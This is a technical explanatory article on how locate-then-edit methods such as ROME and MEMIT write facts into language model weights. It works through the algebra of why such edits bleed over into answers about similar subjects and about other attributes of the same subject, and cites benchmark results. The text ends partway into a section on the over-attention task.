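# How factual edits to language models change answers about similar subjects and other relations

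## How a factual edit is written into a language model

Knowledge editing techniques change individual facts in a trained language model without retraining it. A developer may want to replace the name of a former office-holder or correct an error learned from the training text. The best-known methods compute a change to one or a few weight matrices and add it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The edited model usually gives the new answer, but its answers about facts that the edit was not meant to change often change too, which researchers call bleed-over.

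The editing methods treat a weight matrix as a memory, with a vector representing the subject as the lookup key. If two subjects have similar keys, whatever is stored under one will also be partly retrieved under the other. Much of the discussion of bleed-over relies on this idea, but how far it explains the failures depends on exactly what the method writes into the matrix and under which key.

### Facts, tokens and layers

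Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. An example that recurs in editing papers is (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French). Darrieux was a French film actress, and the edit replaces French with English. The new fact is deliberately false so that the model gives it a low probability before the edit. If "English" is the most probable answer afterwards, the edit must have caused the change. To test for a fact, researchers prompt the model with text such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and look at the probabilities of the next word.

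A language model of the transformer type first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, the running representation, and every layer adds two things to it:

h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ is the running representation after layer l. The term a⁽ˡ⁾ comes from attention, which brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it, never from later ones. The last token of "Danielle Darrieux" is therefore the first point in the prompt at which the model has the whole name to work with. The term m⁽ˡ⁾ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token separately. It consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them:

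k = σ(Ux), m = Wk

The input x is a normalised copy of the running representation. The first matrix U expands it into a longer vector k, and the output matrix W maps k back to the original length. Locate-then-edit methods change W but not U.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for the right place to edit a fact in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers ran 1,000 factual prompts through the model and added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal vector at a time to its value without the noise and measured how much of the probability returned. Restoring only the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs' contributions had a peak effect of 6.6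 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers conjectured from this that MLPs in the middle layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and output properties of that subject, which attention in later layers carries to the end of the prompt.

### The output matrix as an associative memory

There are two versions of the memory idea, and they use the word "key" differently. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treated each neuron's row of weights in the first matrix as a key and the matching vector in the second matrix as its value. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the text fragments that activated each one most. Human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. But a layer's output usually depends on many neurons together. A typical input activated between 10 and 50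 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it.

Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole activation vector k as one key. This makes the output matrix W a linear associative memory, which Kohonen and Anderson described separately in 1972. Such a memory stores pairs of vectors, keys k₁, k₂, … and values v₁, v₂, …, in one matrix so that Wkᵢ ≈ vᵢ for every pair. If the keys are at right angles to each other and of unit length, W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … satisfies this exactly, because multiplying it by kᵢ leaves only vᵢ. When keys overlap, the other terms don't fully cancel, but one can still choose the W that minimizes the total squared error. The editing procedure assumes that ordinary training has left W at this optimum. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because the pairs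 that a trained matrix supposedly stores are unknown.

"Key" from here on means the activation vector k, the sense that the editors use.

### ROME, step by step

Meng and colleagues based their editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on this account. It changes one output matrix in one layer (layer 18 of GPT-2 XL) in three steps.

**Reading the key.** ROME needs one vector to stand for Danielle Darrieux. The activation at the last token of her name varies with whatever text comes before it, so the editor places short random texts in front of the name and averages the results:

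kₑ = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

The xⱼ are the random prefixes, s is the name, and k(·) is the activation at the name's last token. The paper's main text gives 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while its appendix gives 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. The averaging helps only moderately, as ROME's overall score on the team's benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1 without any prefix. The average is computed from the name and random text, so kₑ may contain nothing about mother tongues.

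**Choosing the value.** Next the editor needs a vector vₑ that will make the model answer "English" when the MLP puts it out at the last token of the name. It finds one by gradient descent. The weights stay fixed at this stage. The editor overwrites the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector z, lets the later layers run as usual, and adjusts z to reduce

L(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ −log P_z(o′ | xⱼ + q) + D_KL( P_z(· | q₀) ‖ P(· | q₀) )

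In the first term, o′ is the edited object, "English", and q is the prompt about Darrieux's mother tongue. The term shrinks as "English" becomes more probable after that prompt, whichever random prefix comes before it. P_z is the model's probability with z in place, and P is the original model's probability.

The second term discourages changes to the subject's other properties. Its prompt q₀ has the form "{subject} is a", here "Danielle Darrieux is a". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the unedited model would continue the prompt with something like "French actress", a vector z that made the model describe her as a politician would increase this term. Meng and colleagues call such changes in what kind of thing the subject is "essence drift".

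The protection is narrow, though. It covers only the next word after one short phrase, so it leaves out where Darrieux lived, when she died and whom she married, except where these facts affect that word. It is also only a penalty, which the optimiser can accept in order to reduce the first term, so it does not rule out any change. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model produced one text that described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

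**Solving for the weight change.** The editor now has a pair (kₑ, vₑ) and wants a new matrix Ŵ that returns vₑ for kₑ while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. With the old keys as the columns of a matrix K and their values as the columns of V, the problem is

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵkₑ = vₑ

and its solution is the formula at the centre of this literature:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, with C = KKᵀ and Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

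The edit changes the weights by Δ = Ŵ − W. Since W was already the least-squares optimum, the edit raises the error on the old pairs by ‖ΔK‖², which equals the trace of ΔCΔᵀ. The best Δ minimizes this increase while satisfying Δkₑ = vₑ − Wkₑ. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives ΔC = Λkₑᵀ, where Λ is a vector of multipliers, so Δ = Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ. Substituting this into the constraint determines Λ.

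When a later key reaches the layer, the row vector (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ multiplies it to give a single number, which measures how strongly the key resembles kₑ once C has reweighted its directions. That number then multiplies the column vector Λ, and the result is added to the MLP's output. Λ always points along vₑ − Wkₑ, the difference between the new value and the old one, so every token that passes through the layer receives some multiple of the same vector. For kₑ itself, the division inside Λ makes the multiple exactly one. For other keys it is usually some other number, which Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) define as a coefficient p in *Knowledge in Superposition*. Because the update is the product of one column and one row, it has rank one, which is where the editor's name comes from.

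### What the covariance matrix protects

C is the uncentred second-moment matrix of the keys. The true K is unavailable, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 activation vectors collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. They sampled from all tokens, including commas and words like "the", not just subject names. Only the relative sizes of C's entries affect ROME's edit, because multiplying C by a constant multiplies Λ by that constant and divides C⁻¹kₑ by it.

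C makes the edit respond most strongly to whatever is unusual about the subject's key, where random text is least likely to trigger it. Suppose that keys have only two coordinates, and that the first varies a great deal in ordinary text and the second very little, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If kₑ = (1, 1), then C⁻¹kₑ = (0.01, 1). The edit responds a hundred times as strongly to the second coordinate as to the first, although the two are equal in the key.

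Some later restatements of ROME's update leave out C. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, print it as (vₑ − Wkₑ)kₑᵀ / kₑᵀkₑ, which is the formula above with C replaced by the identity matrix, and conclude that ROME has no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts. The original update does have one, but its protection is statistical. The quantity being minimised, ‖ΔK‖², is a sum over all keys in the sample, most of which are unrelated to French actresses or even to people. This sum can be very small even when the edit makes a large change at a few keys, if those keys share the rare directions that C⁻¹ emphasises. The objective gives no special protection to the key of any particular other person.

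In tests on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new object more probable than the old one in effectively all cases, and for 96.4 per cent of paraphrased prompts. This shows that a rank-one change at that location can insert a new fact. It is weaker evidence that the old fact was stored there, since a strong enough signal added at the subject's last token might override information from elsewhere.

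### Many edits at once, and the editors of 2025 and 2026

ROME writes one fact at a time, and Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands at once with an editor named MEMIT. MEMIT also takes its keys from the subject's last token, but in a range of layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). For each fact it first finds, by gradient descent, the running representation that the last layer of the range ought to hold. It then works upwards through the range and lets each layer contribute a roughly equal share of the required change, recomputing the keys as it goes because every altered layer changes what the next one receives. Within a layer, MEMIT gives up ROME's exact constraint and minimises the summed squared error on old and new pairs together, which leads to

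Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys, the columns of R are the changes in value that those keys still need, and C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text times a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old pairs count. For a single edit this reduces to r(C₀⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (1 + kₑᵀC₀⁻¹kₑ), the same row vector as in ROME with a scale that falls short of the full change. The choice of key has outlasted both editors. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, still define it as the activation at the subject's last token, for their own method of applying edits one after another and for the others that they analyse. They show that ROME, MEMIT, the batch editor EMMET and AlphaEdit all follow from one objective with different weights on new and old pairs. AlphaEdit, from 2025, projects the update onto directions that the keys of ordinary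 text hardly use, and Suresh and Hariharan have since tried it on models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 families. It changes how the update treats old keys and leaves the place where the editor reads the new key as it was.

### Two kinds of bleed-over

Suppose the edit has succeeded and the model now completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". A researcher can then check whether the edit has damaged the model's answers about similar subjects or other relations.

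An edit that changes Darrieux's native language from French to English can be checked for side effects in two ways. The first is to keep the relation and change the subject. The philosopher Montesquieu was also a native French speaker, so if the model now rates "English" as more likely than "French" for him too, the edit has bled over to a similar subject. The second is to keep the subject and change the relation. Darrieux was an actress, and the edit has bled over to another of her attributes if the model now gives her a different profession.

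Standard benchmarks measure an edit's effect on similar subjects much more thoroughly than its effect on other relations. CounterFact, the collection of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues assembled to test ROME, supplies ten neighbourhood prompts with each edit. Each prompt asks about a different subject that shares the edited relation and the original object. For the Darrieux edit, *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) gives the example "Michel Rocard is a native speaker of", about a French politician. A question about Montesquieu's mother tongue is of the same kind. The specificity score is the share of these prompts for which the model still gives "French" a higher probability than "English". Meng and colleagues chose these subjects because they expected them to lie close to the edited one in the model's internal space, and so to be the most exposed to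 a linear edit. CounterFact has no matching score for other facts about Darrieux, such as her profession, so a high specificity score covers similar subjects only.

Damage to other attributes is also harder to identify, because some changes follow from the edit. In *SWEA* (2024), GPT-J gave Darrieux's birthplace as London after MEMIT edited her mother tongue, and as the United Kingdom after PMET, a refinement of MEMIT, made the same edit. In *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), a Llama 3 model given that edit by a different editor described her as a British actress from London with English and French ancestry. The new birthplace may follow from the edit, since a native speaker of English is more likely to come from England than from Bordeaux, and CounterFact's consistency measure gives higher scores to text that resembles articles about people who have the new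 property. But many people grow up in France speaking English, and the edit did not specify a new birthplace. Profession is a cleaner test because it has no logical connection with mother tongue, and the Llama 3 text still called Darrieux an actress.

When researchers test the same edited models on both other relations and other subjects, they find far more errors on other relations. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to edit recent Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, then counted how often the models preferred the edited object on prompts where it was not the right answer. The models did so in 70 to 75 per cent of cases when the prompt paired the edited subject with another relation, and in 18 to 21 per cent when it paired another subject with the edited relation. The paper describes the lower rate as virtually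 no overfitting, which seems generous for nearly one in five, but some of it probably predates the edits. Suresh and Hariharan found that an unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters already preferred the false object on about 10 per cent of CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts.

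## How much of an edit reaches another fact

The update formula determines how far an edit to Danielle Darrieux changes what the same layer outputs for Montesquieu. Let δ = vₑ − Wkₑ be the change in value that the editor wants at Darrieux's key, and let kⱼ be Montesquieu's key. After the edit, the layer's output at the last token of his name is

Ŵkⱼ = Wkⱼ + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkⱼ = Wkⱼ + p·δ, with p = kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ

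This p is the interference coefficient that Hu and colleagues define. Montesquieu's value moves along the same line as Darrieux's, but p times as far. If p is 0.3, his value receives 30 per cent of the change that was meant to make the model treat her as a native speaker of English.

This result is exact for ROME. The edit changes one matrix in one layer, so the layers below it are unaffected and kⱼ is the same vector as in the unedited model. Any approximation arises only in the layers above. MEMIT's smaller scale reduces the changes for Darrieux and Montesquieu by the same factor, so for MEMIT p is Montesquieu's change as a fraction of the change Darrieux actually receives. Each layer that MEMIT edits has its own keys and C, and therefore its own p.

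### What p measures

If kⱼ is identical to kₑ, the numerator and denominator of p are equal, so p is 1. This is common. Two prompts that open with "Danielle Darrieux" produce the same key at the last token of her name, whatever follows, because a token can't attend to later tokens. When other text comes before the name, the key varies a little. kₑ is the average key over a set of random prefixes, so p averages exactly 1 over those prefixes. Darrieux's value therefore moves further than the editor intended in some contexts and less far in others.

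To see when p is zero, it helps to change coordinates. Let z = C^(−1/2)k, where C^(−1/2) is the inverse of the matrix square root of C. Then

p = zₑ·zⱼ / zₑ·zₑ

This change of coordinates is called whitening. If C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, the average of zzᵀ is C^(−1/2)CC^(−1/2), which is the identity matrix. In the new coordinates, ordinary keys are equally large in every direction on average, and no two coordinates are correlated. (Strict whitening subtracts the mean first. C is uncentred, so here the mean key is one more direction that most keys share, and whitening gives it less weight.) Two keys have p = 0 when they are at right angles after whitening, whatever their original angle.

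Whitened similarity, the cosine of the angle between zₑ and zⱼ, is only one of the two factors in p. The other is the ratio of their lengths:

p = cos(zₑ, zⱼ) × |zⱼ| / |zₑ|

A long key therefore receives more of an edit than a short one at the same angle. p can exceed 1, and it can also be negative, which moves the neighbour's value away from the new answer. It also depends on which of the two subjects is edited, so a single similarity score for the pair can't capture it. If the researcher edits Montesquieu instead and looks at Darrieux, the ratio of lengths is inverted but the cosine stays the same.

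### A worked example

Suppose keys have two coordinates and C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Whitening then halves the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. Let the edited key be kₑ = (2, 1). Then C⁻¹kₑ = (0.5, 1) and the denominator is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, so a key (a, b) receives p = (0.5a + b) / 2.

| Other key | Raw cosine with (2, 1) | Other key after whitening | p when (2, 1) is the edited key | p in the reverse direction |
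|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.6 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | (−0.5, 2) | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| (0, 2) | 0.45 | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.5 |

The key (2, −1) receives none of the edit, even though its raw vector is the closest to kₑ. The two vectors agree in the first coordinate, where most keys are large, and disagree in the second. After whitening, the agreement and disagreement cancel exactly. With the identity matrix in place of C, the key would receive 0.6 of the edit.

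The key (−1, 2) is at right angles to kₑ but still receives three quarters of the change. If (−1, 2) is the edited key, the denominator is 4.25 instead of 2, and (2, 1) receives 1.5 / 4.25, or about 0.35, of the change.

A long key can have a p near 1 even when its direction differs from that of kₑ, although Hu and colleagues treat such a value as a sign that two keys are very similar. In the last row, (0, 2) receives the whole edit while its whitened cosine with kₑ is only 0.71, because it is long enough to make up for the angle. High values of p between real subjects may reflect similar directions, long keys or both.

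### From a changed value to a changed answer

A leak of p·δ is a change in a vector inside the model, but a test prompt only shows whether the answer changes. Relating the two requires an assumption about the layers in between. The simplest is a linear readout, in which the final scores change in proportion to the change in the value, and in the same way for both subjects.

Those scores are logits, the numbers the model converts into probabilities. When two answers' logits differ by x, the odds between them are eˣ to 1. Suppose the edit raises the logit of "English" relative to "French" by 10 for Darrieux, and that for Montesquieu the unedited model's logit for "French" is 4 higher than for "English", which gives odds of about 55 to 1. The leak raises "English" relative to "French" by 10p for Montesquieu, so the model's answer flips only if p exceeds 0.4.

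In the worked example, a neighbour at (−1, 2) would receive a shift of 7.5, which would change its answer. If the researcher instead edited that neighbour with the same strength, and the subject at (2, 1) had the same margin, the shift at (2, 1) would be about 3.5 and its answer would stay the same. So editing a fact about one person can corrupt a fact about another, even when the reverse edit would leave the first person's answer unchanged.

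Because of this threshold, CounterFact's specificity score does not directly measure the size of the leak. With p = 0.3, Montesquieu's margin falls from 4 to 1 and the odds in favour of "French" fall from 55 to 1 to less than 3 to 1, yet the score counts this as a success because "French" is still ahead. The answer for a neighbour whose margin started at 0.5 would flip at p = 0.05. A low specificity score may therefore reflect large leaks or small margins before the edit. Meng and colleagues also report the average difference between the two probabilities, which can capture some of the damage that doesn't cause a flip.

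Real transformers are nonlinear above the edited layer. They normalise the running representation, later MLPs transform it, and attention determines how much of it reaches the end of the prompt. The same change in value might therefore have a large effect for Montesquieu and a small one for another French speaker. The other tokens in the prompt also receive multiples of δ, so there is more than one leak to add up. The threshold of 0.4 illustrates the mechanism, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold in a real model.

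### What C limits

ROME chooses its update to disturb ordinary text as little as possible, and it is easy to work out how little that is. Take C again as the average of kkᵀ. The average of p² over the keys in the sample is then

kₑᵀC⁻¹CC⁻¹kₑ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)² = 1 / kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ

The average squared leak is therefore the reciprocal of the denominator of p. No other update to the same layer that installs the new value at kₑ gives a lower average. Keys that are unusual compared with those from ordinary text have a large denominator, so edits at those keys cause little disturbance on average.

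The denominator, kᵀC⁻¹k, averages to the number of coordinates over the sample, so it is about that large for a typical key. The keys of GPT-2 XL have 6,400 coordinates, so an edit at a typical key has an average squared p of 1/6,400, or a p of about 0.0125. In the example with two coordinates, the same calculation gives 1/2, which is why the leaks there were so large.

An average p of around one per cent leaves room for severe damage to a few facts. If the average of p² is 1/6,400, then at most one key in 1,024 can have a p above 0.4, because a larger share would push the average too high. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, that is up to 97 keys. They could include every French actress, politician and philosopher named in the sample without raising the average. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) describes C as a constraint that keeps an edited model from forgetting unrelated knowledge. That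 description is fair if "unrelated" is taken literally, since facts about similar subjects may still be damaged.

Tests on randomly chosen facts can also miss severe damage to neighbouring facts. Meng and colleagues used one such test, zsRE, which pairs each edit with a question about another, randomly chosen fact. After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, GPT-2 XL's accuracy on those random facts was 23.2 per cent, compared with 24.2 before. On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, the same kind of fine-tuning reduced the share of correct preferences from 78.1 to 40.4 per cent. Fine-tuning doesn't use C, so this comparison does not measure ROME's leak.

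Hu and colleagues attribute the leak to superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal. Some overlap is unavoidable, because at most 6,400 keys in a layer of GPT-2 XL can be orthogonal to one another and CounterFact alone has 20,391 subjects. But a space of that size has room for far more directions that are nearly orthogonal, and a p of 0.01 would almost never change an answer. Superposition therefore explains why p is rarely exactly zero, but not why it would be large for a particular pair of subjects.

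### When the code used two different keys

Some of the damage in early experiments with ROME had a more mundane cause. The code that Meng and colleagues released did not match their formula. In some places it used kₑ, the key averaged over random prefixes, and in others the single key k° that the subject produces in the edit prompt with nothing in front of it. The update was in fact

Δ = (vₑ − Wk°)(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀk°

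Multiplying this Δ by k° gives vₑ − Wk°, so the edit still works on the prompt that produced k°. The danger is that the denominator can be close to zero. In the correct formula, it is the squared length of the whitened key, which is always positive. With two different keys, it is the dot product of the whitened keys, which can be close to zero when they are nearly at right angles.

In the worked example, if kₑ stays at (2, 1) but k° is (2, −0.9), the denominator falls from 2 to 0.1, and the neighbour at (−1, 2) receives 15 times the intended change instead of 0.75 times. Every other leak also grows by a factor of 20, including those at commas and at words like "the".

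Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, measured this in real models by comparing CounterFact edits known to ruin a model with 1,000 random edits from the rest of the collection. The average size of the denominator in GPT-2 XL was 0.04 for the ruinous edits and 9.60 for the random edits. In GPT-J it was 0.04 and 12.78. Only the relative sizes matter, because rescaling C rescales the denominator. The numerators differed by a factor of about two at most in these models. A single ruinous edit could raise GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 69 to more than 26,000, while the worst of the random edits left it at 74. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, independently found the same mismatch and show an example in which the edited model repeats one word over and over.

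The two keys differ greatly for some subjects and hardly at all for others. Yang and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all of the edits that made the model collapse concerned a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token has nothing before it to attend to, and in these models its key lies far from the keys of later tokens. The averaged key barely reflects this case, because nearly all of the prompts that go into the average have random text before the subject. When the researchers put random text in front of the prompts that had led to collapse, the keys moved back among the normal ones. Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 mostly avoid this problem because their tokenizers insert a special marker before the text, and when Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed as well. Even with the marker, Llama 2 collapsed on 21 of CounterFact's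 21,919 facts. The subjects in those cases all ended in a full stop, and Yang and colleagues don't explain them.

Gupta and colleagues reported that ruinous edits occurred with CounterFact but never with zsRE, and they could not explain why. The position of the subject in the prompt may also account for this difference, because zsRE prompts are questions, which rarely begin with their subject.

The repair is to use the same key throughout. Gupta and colleagues call the version with the averaged key r-ROME, and Yang and colleagues call theirs C-ROME. With C-ROME, the edits that had previously ruined GPT-2 XL raised its perplexity to at most 71, close to the unedited model's 69. But only 5 per cent of those edits took effect, compared with more than 90 per cent of normal ones. A small p would produce this result. The edit was written under the averaged key, but the test prompt put the subject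 in first position, where its key was almost at right angles to the averaged one. The near-zero product that had caused the problem in the old denominator now kept the edit from taking effect on its own subject. When Yang and colleagues put a random prefix in front of the test prompts, all of the edits to GPT-2 XL worked on the original wording, but only 17 per cent carried over to paraphrases.

It is less clear how much ordinary bleed-over the mismatch caused. In 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, Gupta and colleagues obtained a specificity score of 75.8 with the original code and 80.6 with r-ROME. In GPT-2 XL, the score rose only from 75.8 to 76.4. The gain for GPT-J may be smaller than it looks, because Meng and colleagues had already scored 78.9 on that model with their own code, in a smaller run of 2,000 edits. Most of the errors on neighbourhood prompts remained after the repair. The maintainers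 of EasyEdit, an open-source library of editing methods, agreed to add r-ROME, so results from that library may depend on which version the researchers ran.

Nor did the repair make it safe to apply many edits one after another. Hu and colleagues show that an untouched fact then receives the sum of all the leaks,

p(k₁, kⱼ)δ₁ + p(k₂, kⱼ)δ₂ + … + p(kₙ, kⱼ)δₙ

where k₁ to kₙ are the edited keys and each δ is the change in value that was still needed when its turn came. An edited fact receives a similar sum from all the edits that come after it, so the earliest edits suffer most. Hu and colleagues expect the total to grow in proportion to the number of edits, but this holds only if the leaks keep pushing in a common direction. Leaks with random signs would partly cancel, and their sum would grow more like the square root of that number. In Gupta and colleagues' test with r-ROME, GPT-J's specificity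 score was 59.5 after 5,000 successive edits, compared with 80.6 when they made each edit separately to a fresh copy of the model. The updates also grew larger as the sequence went on, so the number of leaks was probably not the only reason for the decline.

### What the algebra can show

The derivation of p requires only a matrix W, a vector kₑ to edit, a new output for that vector and an invertible C. W doesn't have to store facts. If it were filled with random numbers, the same update would still change the output for every other vector kⱼ by exactly p·δ. The derivation also doesn't require training to have left W at a least-squares optimum. If V is defined as the outputs W currently gives for the keys in K, then W fits them perfectly, and ROME's update is the smallest change to those outputs that produces the new one.

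Meng and colleagues introduce the memory view as one that applies to any linear operation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) relies on the same observation and reports ROME edits to several linear maps inside Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. The update can be computed for each of those maps, whether or not any of them holds facts. A successful edit, or a leak of the predicted size, is therefore not evidence that the edited matrix stores the model's knowledge of Darrieux.

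Differences between edit locations are more informative, because ROME uses the same algebra at every location, so the differences must come from the model. Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits were best at carrying over to paraphrases and leaving neighbouring subjects unchanged when made in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. This result also does not show whether the facts are stored there.

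An edit with ROME changes only W, so every altered answer, about any subject, must begin as some multiple of δ at one or more tokens of the prompt. No experiment could refute the shared-key explanation if it claimed only this. A narrower version can be tested: that the overlap between two subjects' keys, measured at the last token of each name, determines which facts change. Whether this is true depends on how training has arranged the keys of different subjects, and Hu and colleagues' measurements range from around 0 for most pairs to nearly 1 for a few. It also depends on whether later layers process a leaked value for Montesquieu in the same way as the intended one for Darrieux. If the answer about Montesquieu changes when p at his name is close to zero, the formula still holds, but the change must have entered at another token of the prompt.

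## Changes to other attributes of the edited subject

The interference coefficient p gives the clearest prediction for facts that share the edited subject. A prompt about Danielle Darrieux's profession gives the edited layer the same key, or nearly the same key, as a prompt about her mother tongue. p is therefore at or near 1, and all or nearly all of the change in value intended for one fact also reaches the other. If p alone determined the outcome, an edit would disturb every answer about its subject. Researchers do find heavy damage to these answers, but many remain unchanged, and p can't explain which ones.

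### Why one key serves every relation

The model's activations at each token don't depend on later tokens, so the key at the last token of the name is the same in "Danielle Darrieux's profession is" as in "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is". A change to W that affects one of these prompts at that token therefore also affects the other, whether the editor uses the covariance matrix C or AlphaEdit's projection. An editor would have to take its key from a later token, after the relation has appeared, to distinguish the two prompts.

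The same constraint applies before any edit. When the model processes the subject's name, it has not yet read the relation, so the MLPs have to supply many attributes at once and later layers have to select among them. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how attention heads contribute to that selection in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Attention heads are the units of an attention layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads read the subject's tokens and output the same attribute whatever relation the prompt contains. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raised the score of "basketball".

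The keys are identical only if the text before the name is identical too. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" puts the relation before the name, so attention can carry information about the relation into the model's representation of the name. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured this effect by computing the average distance between keys in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They wrote 100 facts about one person, John Smith, in two sentence forms, and did the same with 100 different names.

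| Sentence form | Same subject, different relations | Different subjects |
|---|---|---|
| {subject}'s {relation} is … | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| The name of the {relation} of {subject} is … | 10.5 | 26.2 |

The zero is expected from the reading order. The 10.5 shows that relation words in front of the name move the key by about two fifths of the distance between the keys of two different people. This would correspond to a cosine of about 0.84 if all keys had the same length and the keys of different people were at right angles. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, measured the cosine directly in Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same family, and found 0.88 to 0.92 between the keys that one fact produces when phrased as a statement, a question and an instruction.

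These similarities are measured before whitening, which may move the two versions of a key further apart and make p lower than the cosine suggests. The main benchmarks for other attributes, discussed below, put the relation before the subject, so p in those tests is probably high but not exactly 1.

### Which changes count as damage

A test for bleed-over has to leave out the facts that should change along with the edited one. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) did this by hand in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For each of the 54 relations in their benchmark, RippleEdits, they listed the relations that depend on it and wrote a logical rule for working out each new answer. The list for "mother" includes sibling, aunt and uncle. Questions about the listed relations test what they call logical generalization. Questions about the same subject and any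 unlisted relation test relation specificity. For example, after an edit that gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, the model should still name the same mother.

Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so a model whose other facts were unchanged would score 100 on relation specificity. These are the averages for GPT-2 XL over the benchmark's three sets of facts (recent, random and popular). MEND, the third editor, is a trained network that converts gradients into weight changes.

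| Test | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation specificity (answers that should stay) | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| Logical generalization (answers that should follow from the edit) | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |

The edited model lost more than 60 per cent of the answers that should have stayed the same. With ROME and MEMIT, it does worse on the second test than on the first. This makes it hard to defend some of the damage as the result of working out an edit's consequences and overshooting, because a model that did this ought to do well on the second test.

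The problem also occurred in larger models. After ROME edits, the original LLaMA with 7 billion parameters kept 38.9 per cent of its answers on random facts and 20.6 per cent on facts about popular subjects. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, kept about 51 per cent on both. Cohen and colleagues also tried a method that leaves the weights unchanged and puts "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. LLaMA then kept 69.6 per cent of its answers on random facts and 78.0 per cent on popular ones. So the model lost some correct answers when the prompt merely mentioned a false fact about the subject, and many more when the fact was written into the weights. The comparison is slightly inexact because each method was scored on the edits that succeeded with it.

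The errors also varied. The researchers read 200 of LLaMA's failures after ROME edits, drawn from across the benchmark. In 45 per cent, the model gave no answer and produced text such as "unknown" or "a mystery". In another 34.5 per cent, it named a wrong object or wrote something unrelated. A test that only checks whether "English" has replaced "actress" would miss cases where the edit destroys the old answer without putting the edited object in its place.

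*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) repeated the relation-specificity test on 120 of the popular edits. In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 53 per cent of answers survived ROME and 41 per cent survived MEMIT. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 27 and 38 per cent. MEMIT's higher figure in GPT-2 XL may be partly an artefact, because only 55 per cent of its edits worked there and a failed edit is less likely to damage other answers.

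Hand-written lists work for clear cases, but not for relations that are linked only by probability, such as mother tongue and birthplace. However, the scores are low enough that moving a few such relations from one list to the other would probably not change the overall conclusion.

### How often the edited object takes over

RippleEdits counts wrong answers of every kind. The Relation task in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests more specifically how often the new object appears in answers to questions unrelated to it.

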